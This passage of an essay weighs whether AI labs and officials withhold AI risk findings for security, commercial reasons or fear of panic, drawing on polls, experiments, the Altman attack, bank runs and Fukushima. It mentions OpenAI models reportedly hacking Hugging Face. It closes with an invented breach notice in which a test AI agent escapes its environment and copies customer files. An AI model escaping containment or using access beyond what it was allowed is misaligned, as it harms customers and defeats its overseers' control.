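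Anthropic also published research on 30 November about the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Goldwasser writes that the attack it describes would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. So Anthropic published two findings that nobody could soon use to cause harm and withheld one that somebody might, as the security account predicts. This also counts against the idea that the company was afraid of frightening people, because news of a possible flaw in the replacement standards was bound to worry them, and Anthropic released it two days before the government told its operators to adopt those standards quickly.

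Another, less flattering explanation for the pattern is that a company might publish harmless but impressive discoveries only because they are good advertising for its AI model.

### Commercial secrets with a security label

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, and needed to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too dangerous. A company in that position has reasons to hide an embarrassing accident, and it can defend its secrecy more easily in public by saying that disclosure would help hackers than by saying that it would lower the share price.

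The two accounts are hard to separate in the decision not to publish exact discovery dates. A rival government might learn from the dates how quickly the models are improving. The dates would also show how long the companies and officials knew about the weaknesses before they told anyone else.

No published test separates security reasons for secrecy from commercial ones, but a few signs would help. A genuine security reason covers the details that help an attacker, and it usually stops applying once defenders have fixed the problem. If the labs still refuse to discuss these findings after the affected systems have been replaced worldwide, they will need another reason. A company worried about attackers should also be willing to share the findings with competitors that run the same vulnerable software, which a company protecting a trade secret would not do. Eight technology companies, including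 Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance in December, but that doesn't show that all eight saw the findings.

The best check would be for an expert with no stake in the matter to read the withheld material and confirm that it is dangerous. The NSA can't do this impartially because it breaks codes and can use an unpublished weakness, which would give it a reason for secrecy unrelated to panic or protecting the public. Academic cryptographers would be better placed if they were free to say publicly whether the secrecy was justified.

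The security argument for secrecy is weakest when the secret is a rule. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that its reason for keeping this regulation hidden isn't clear. The test results for a dangerous model could help an attacker, but it is much harder to see how it would help to know that the government reviews models and sometimes rejects them.

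### Leaders who fear what the public will do with AI

The danger itself can also alarm officials. VandeHei writes that the labs' progress "spooked" the NSA. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". This could be read as elites panicking, the third of Clarke and Chess's relationships. Soghoian's objection to the NSA's plans gives that reading some support, since he told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". But people who haven't seen the findings can't judge whether the fear was excessive.

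Writers who use the phrase "elite panic" about AI tend to use it in a different sense. In UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024), Jacob Mchangama, who directs a free speech think tank, applied it to the fear that AI-made lies would overwhelm democracy. He argues that whenever a new technology lets more people speak in public, the old gatekeepers worry that ordinary people are too fickle and ignorant to have unfiltered access to information. He counted three waves of elite panic in the digital age, the first over Russian disinformation after the 2016 US election, the second over Covid-19 and the third over AI. His example of the AI wave was a World Economic Forum survey of about 1,500 experts, who had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk for the next two years.

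Mchangama is more convincing about the earlier waves. He cites 91 laws against false or misleading information that governments around the world passed between 2016 and 2022, and says that they led to the arrest of journalists and other critics of official policy. Those laws look like harmful action driven by fear, but almost all must predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. For the AI wave, he cites a survey in which experts expressed worry, which falls short of panic. He also cites a 2023 court ruling that US officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed it in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

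His use of "elite panic" is closest to Clarke and Chess's idea of elites who themselves panic, but he applies it to public debate rather than disasters. The gatekeepers he describes distrust the public's judgement and expect people to believe lies rather than stampede. They also want to restrict what other people say, whereas leaders who keep secrets restrict what they themselves reveal.

The 2024 elections went better than the experts had feared. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found that people had used generative AI in campaigns, sometimes deceptively, but saw little sign that it had changed the results. They argue that a larger supply of false content doesn't automatically persuade more people, because voters have limited attention and firm political loyalties.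 This supports Mchangama's view that the alarm was exaggerated, at least for that year and the tools campaigners then had.

Experiments with chatbots give the worried experts more support. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Discussing a political issue with a model changed people's opinions more than reading a static message did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

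These results don't contradict Simon and Altay. A fake video has to get a voter's attention among thousands of other posts, whereas someone talking to a chatbot is already paying attention. Opinion on a single issue may also be easier to change than a vote. But given these experiments, "elite panic" is a poor description of worry about political campaigns run through chatbots.

### Leaders accused of spreading alarm

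Other critics accuse AI executives of frightening the public on purpose. In a classic moral panic, politicians and the press turn a marginal group into a threat to society's values. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that the AI version is "inverted", because the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of AI companies raise the alarm themselves, about an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product. When a company warns that its technology could destroy civilisation, it also advertises how powerful that technology is and draws attention away from present harms such as strained electricity grids and lost jobs.

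In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI industry with tobacco. American cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, in his telling, respond to such evidence by pointing to a much bigger harm in the future. His main evidence is timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed went on to observe one. The timing can't establish a motive, though, and many signatories were academics with no model to sell. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed that the story was working than planned it together.

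In this claim, elites also cause panic, but it differs from Clarke and Chess's account in two ways. These executives supposedly profit from the panic, whereas the police who fired tear gas in the Ghanaian stadium gained nothing from the flight they caused. The claim also concerns moral panic, which Clarke distinguished from panic in physical danger. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so the label fits only if the harm is small. They call much of the public's anxiety about present harms justified, and it is disputed whether the danger of catastrophic harms is small.

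If AI executives profit from public alarm, they have little reason to prevent it, which undermines the argument that labs keep secrets for fear of panic. They would instead publicise spectacular future dangers and play down ordinary failures. Luccioni and LaCroix interpret the Hugging Face breach this way, arguing that talk of "rogue" AI agents presented OpenAI's security failures as the strange behaviour of a machine. However, OpenAI itself reported warning signs it had missed, which counts against this interpretation.

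A warning can also be true even if it serves the person who gives it. Anthropic's announcement about HAWK advertised Anthropic's own model, but HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK within a day, though they had every reason to defend it. Their withdrawal settles one narrow claim about what the model could do. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction so quickly, so listeners have to judge it on the arguments. The speaker's financial interest is a reason to examine those arguments more carefully.

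Some of the most alarming warnings come from people who want the industry to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They don't run an AI company, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building such a system. Luccioni and LaCroix could reply that even sincere critics add to the hype when they treat AI as a single, almost unstoppable force. That may be true of the warning's effect, but it doesn't make the warning false.

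Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they want panic. In *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page on the book's website, they write that government officials should take the problem seriously, and that societies did not survive the Second World War or the Cold War by panicking. They also reject violence against AI researchers, which they say would poison the debate and make international cooperation harder. Their position is consistent with Clarke's definition of panic, because even extreme fear would be proportionate if they are right about the danger. But they can't guarantee that every frightened reader will act as sensibly as they recommend.

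## How people react to bad news about AI, and what disclosure achieves

Most Americans already worry about AI, so officials can't spare them that worry by keeping quiet. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% gave the middle answer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

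These people mostly want regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow development, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a survey of 2,140 adults reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Disaster research defines panic as a reckless effort to reach safety, and wanting safety standards does not fit that definition.

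Polls differ on whether opinion is changing. In September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in between. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from the same month, reported growing concern.

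### Experiments with alarming messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and job losses, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe throughout. The experiments also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but the article focuses on opinions and does not report the petition results.

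Longer texts change opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

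Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They asked before and after Soares gave a talk at Harvard on his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and people who go to a lecture on such a book are not typical of the public.

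None of these experiments measured whether people did anything harmful afterwards, and none told participants about an AI danger that threatened them that day. Reading a headline about eventual extinction is much less alarming than seeing smoke in a stairwell.

### What people have done

So far, people have mostly responded to AI through ordinary politics. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties in that November's midterm elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to a later Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races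 and ballot measures, but campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's own groups did poorly.

Other people went to court, which is not panic, though a company may fear a lawsuit more than a stampede. In September the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies to make them stop developing the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

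### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting an outside gate on fire. The authorities say that within an hour the same man was at OpenAI's headquarters, threatening to burn it down. The attack injured nobody. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas with attempted murder and said he had carried a document about AI and "our impending extinction".

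He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police were also looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

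This one man might fit the definition of panic if the prosecutors are right about him and his fear was excessive. But officials who predict that "the public will panic" mean a great many people, and millions had heard the same arguments about extinction without attacking anyone. An FBI official called the attack planned and "not spontaneous". PauseAI, an activist group whose online forum the suspect had joined, condemned it, as did the Future of Life Institute. Transformer reported that some social media users cheered. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over a separate shooting at the house, reportedly unconnected with the first suspect, and released them pending investigation.

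The attack still matters to anyone deciding what to publish, because one violent reader, like one capable hacker, can be enough to do harm. Nobody has real figures for this risk, but suppose, for illustration, that a warning reaches 300 million people and moves one in every 100 million of them to violence. That would mean three attacks, yet a survey would still find the public calm.

This doesn't mean that labs should have kept more secrets. The danger the suspect allegedly wrote about had been the subject of bestselling books for years, so he could have learned of it even if labs had hidden an incident. Police reportedly found a list of AI executives' home addresses on him, and publishers can leave such addresses out of a warning without weakening it.

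Publishers can also avoid inviting violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman later said he regretted the language. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect. The climate comparison is only an analogy, but it counts against the idea that frightening messages reliably produce attackers.

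### Why a bank run is different

A bank run is the hardest case for the panic research, because it can happen even when everyone acts reasonably. A bank might owe $100 to each of its 100 depositors, or $10,000 in all, but be able to pay only $6,000 at once because it has lent out much of the money. On an ordinary day only a few depositors want cash, so everyone's money is safe.

Then a warning about the bank appears. A depositor who expects 30 withdrawals loses nothing by waiting, but one who expects more than 60 does best to withdraw first, because the sixty-first person in the queue will get nothing that day. If all 100 rush to the bank and their places in the queue are random, each has a 60% chance of getting $100, or $60 on average. A depositor who stays at home gets nothing until the bank can turn its loans into cash, perhaps at a heavy loss. So everyone rushes, and the bank closes even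 if its borrowers would all have repaid in time.

The money is about to run out, so each depositor's fear is proportionate and withdrawing is prudent. Nobody has panicked by the researchers' definition, but the warning has still ruined the bank. An official who worries about this is not making the mistake that Clarke and Chess described.

A guarantee can also prevent a run, and it doesn't require silence. If a central bank promises to lend the other $4,000, the last depositor in the queue is as safe as the first, so nobody has a reason to hurry. Deposit insurance works for the same reason. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig worked out the general version in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

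American officials had a similar worry before 1 January 2000, when many people expected computers that stored years as two digits to fail (Y2K). Clarke writes that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money from banks. John Koskinen, who led the president's commission on Y2K, said that overreaction was becoming "one of the biggest remaining problems". The Federal Reserve stockpiled about $50 billion in extra notes. People withdrew more cash than usual, but there was no general bank run, and much of the cash returned to banks in the new year.

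Clarke treats the officials' worry as an example of the panic myth. That seems a little unfair, because nobody can tell whether depositors would have stayed calm without the extra banknotes and the reassurance. The episode is also a poor precedent for secrecy, since the government had publicised the computer problem while it prepared for withdrawals.

Shortages in shops work in a similar way. During the first weeks of Covid-19, the psychologist Stephen Reicher of the University of St Andrews argued in *The truth about panic* (2020) that stories about "panic buying" lead people to think they will lose out unless they stock up too. Reicher attributes this effect to the language, but a neutral report of long queues might have the same effect, because it also changes what each shopper expects the others to do. He also advises assuring people that essential goods will keep coming, which has the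 same effect for a supermarket as the promised $4,000 has for the bank.

Some AI news could plausibly start a bank run, as the rumours about banks in December 2026 suggest. A warning that named banks without mentioning deposits would be dangerous even if every reader behaved sensibly. Regulators would need to have money ready to cover withdrawals, and say so in the same announcement.

### What people can do with a warning

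How much harm secrecy causes depends on what people could have done if they had known. An evacuation order tells particular people to leave within hours, so delaying it can kill them. Reicher notes that disasters more often harm people who ignored the danger signs than people who overreacted to them.

A notice to patch software mainly helps the people who run the affected systems, though ordinary users can install an update or change a password. Attackers also read the notice and can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. Until a patch exists, briefly delaying disclosure can protect people who cannot switch off the vulnerable part, whereas delaying a flood warning would only leave people less time to act.

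When a catastrophe is forecast years ahead, people have no escape route. They can vote, campaign, give money or change careers, but most of this works only if many other people do it too. Withholding the forecast for a week does almost no harm, but withholding it for years prevents the public from responding in the only way it can. Fear of a political backlash is therefore a bad reason to withhold a forecast, because the backlash may be the only useful response people have.

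For warnings of distant catastrophe from AI, public indifference looks like a bigger problem than panic. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper co-written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. It attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in imagining exponential growth, and says that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

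### The radiation forecasts at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within hours, a government computer system called SPEEDI began forecasting where the wind would carry radioactive material. Officials published the first results on 23 March and most of the rest weeks later.

Meanwhile, thousands of people from the town of Namie had fled to the Tsushima district, north-west of the plant. Norimitsu Onishi and Martin Fackler reported in *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (The New York Times, 2011) that the evacuees spent three nights there while the wind blew towards them from the exploding reactors. Namie's mayor compared withholding the forecasts to murder. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later found no illness among residents that it could attribute directly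 to the radiation, so the known harms are avoidable exposure, years of anxiety and a loss of trust.

Two official inquiries examined the delay, and neither attributed it mainly to fear of panic. The government's investigation committee reported in 2012 that officials thought the forecasts were unusable because the equipment meant to supply SPEEDI with data on the radiation release had failed. It also found that the agencies were confused about whose job it was to publish the forecasts. The committee concluded that even these rough forecasts could have helped towns choose better directions in which to flee. But a commission appointed by Japan's parliament judged that, without data on the release, the forecasts were not reliable enough to set the first evacuation zones.

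Onishi and Fackler reported that Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the crisis, said officials had held back some information, including SPEEDI radiation forecasts, for fear of "creating a panic". Hosono was openly stating the elite panic motive, which no official has done in the AI cases. It was probably one reason among several, but a particularly bad one, because the people of Namie were already evacuating and the forecasts would have shown them which way to go.

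### Writing the notice

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argued in *Adjustment Reactions* (The Synergist, 2005) that a brief early overreaction to a new danger is normal and useful. People pause, check the news constantly, imagine themselves as victims and take precautions they don't need yet. During the anthrax attacks, some hesitated to open their mail. Sandman sees this as a rehearsal that leaves people better prepared and less likely to overreact later. He advises officials to guide the reaction by suggesting better precautions or explaining which ones can wait, and never to ridicule it or tell people not to worry yet.

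His column draws on experience and gives no data for the claim that rehearsal prevents later overreaction. The claim also fits some dangers better than others. Avoiding hamburgers for a fortnight does little harm, but a bank can fail if its customers all withdraw their savings. Early overreaction to most AI incidents would be more like avoiding hamburgers, since people might change passwords unnecessarily or stop using a chatbot for a while.

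Reicher adds that officials should give clear and comprehensive information and avoid the word "panic". By his reasoning, the American official who said in December that people did not need to hoard food may have given some of them the idea. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post about Microsoft's Bing Chat, warns against overstating certainty because doing so gives listeners an easy reason to dismiss the speaker.

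A company could follow most of this advice in a few sentences. The incident in this model notice is invented:

> 14 March, 18:00. On 12 March an AI agent we were testing left its test environment and entered our file-sharing service. It copied files from about 2,100 customer accounts. We discovered this at 09:10 on 13 March and shut the agent down at 09:40. We do not know whether it entered other companies' systems or whether copies of the files still exist elsewhere. If you use the service, change your password today and replace any passwords or access keys you kept in your files. We have emailed every customer whose files we know it copied. We have no advice for other people yet, but that may change. We are not publishing how the agent got out, because other companies use the same software and its maker is still repairing it. The national cybersecurity agency has our full records. We will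 publish the method when the repair is ready. Our next update will be at 18:00 tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the public any of this. A nervous company would be tempted to change the sentence about other people to "there is no risk to the public", but it could not know that while it was still checking other companies' systems. Mentioning the agency matters because many readers will want to know that someone else has seen the evidence, given that 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

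Until the repairs are done, security could justify leaving out the information hazards: the flaw, the instructions that led the agent to it, and the names of other companies whose systems are still vulnerable. Hiding what the agent copied or when the company found out is much harder to justify, because customers need to know how long their files were exposed and what to replace. If the agent had entered a bank, the notice would also have to say whether customers could still get their money, and the bank's regulator would have to confirm that the same day.
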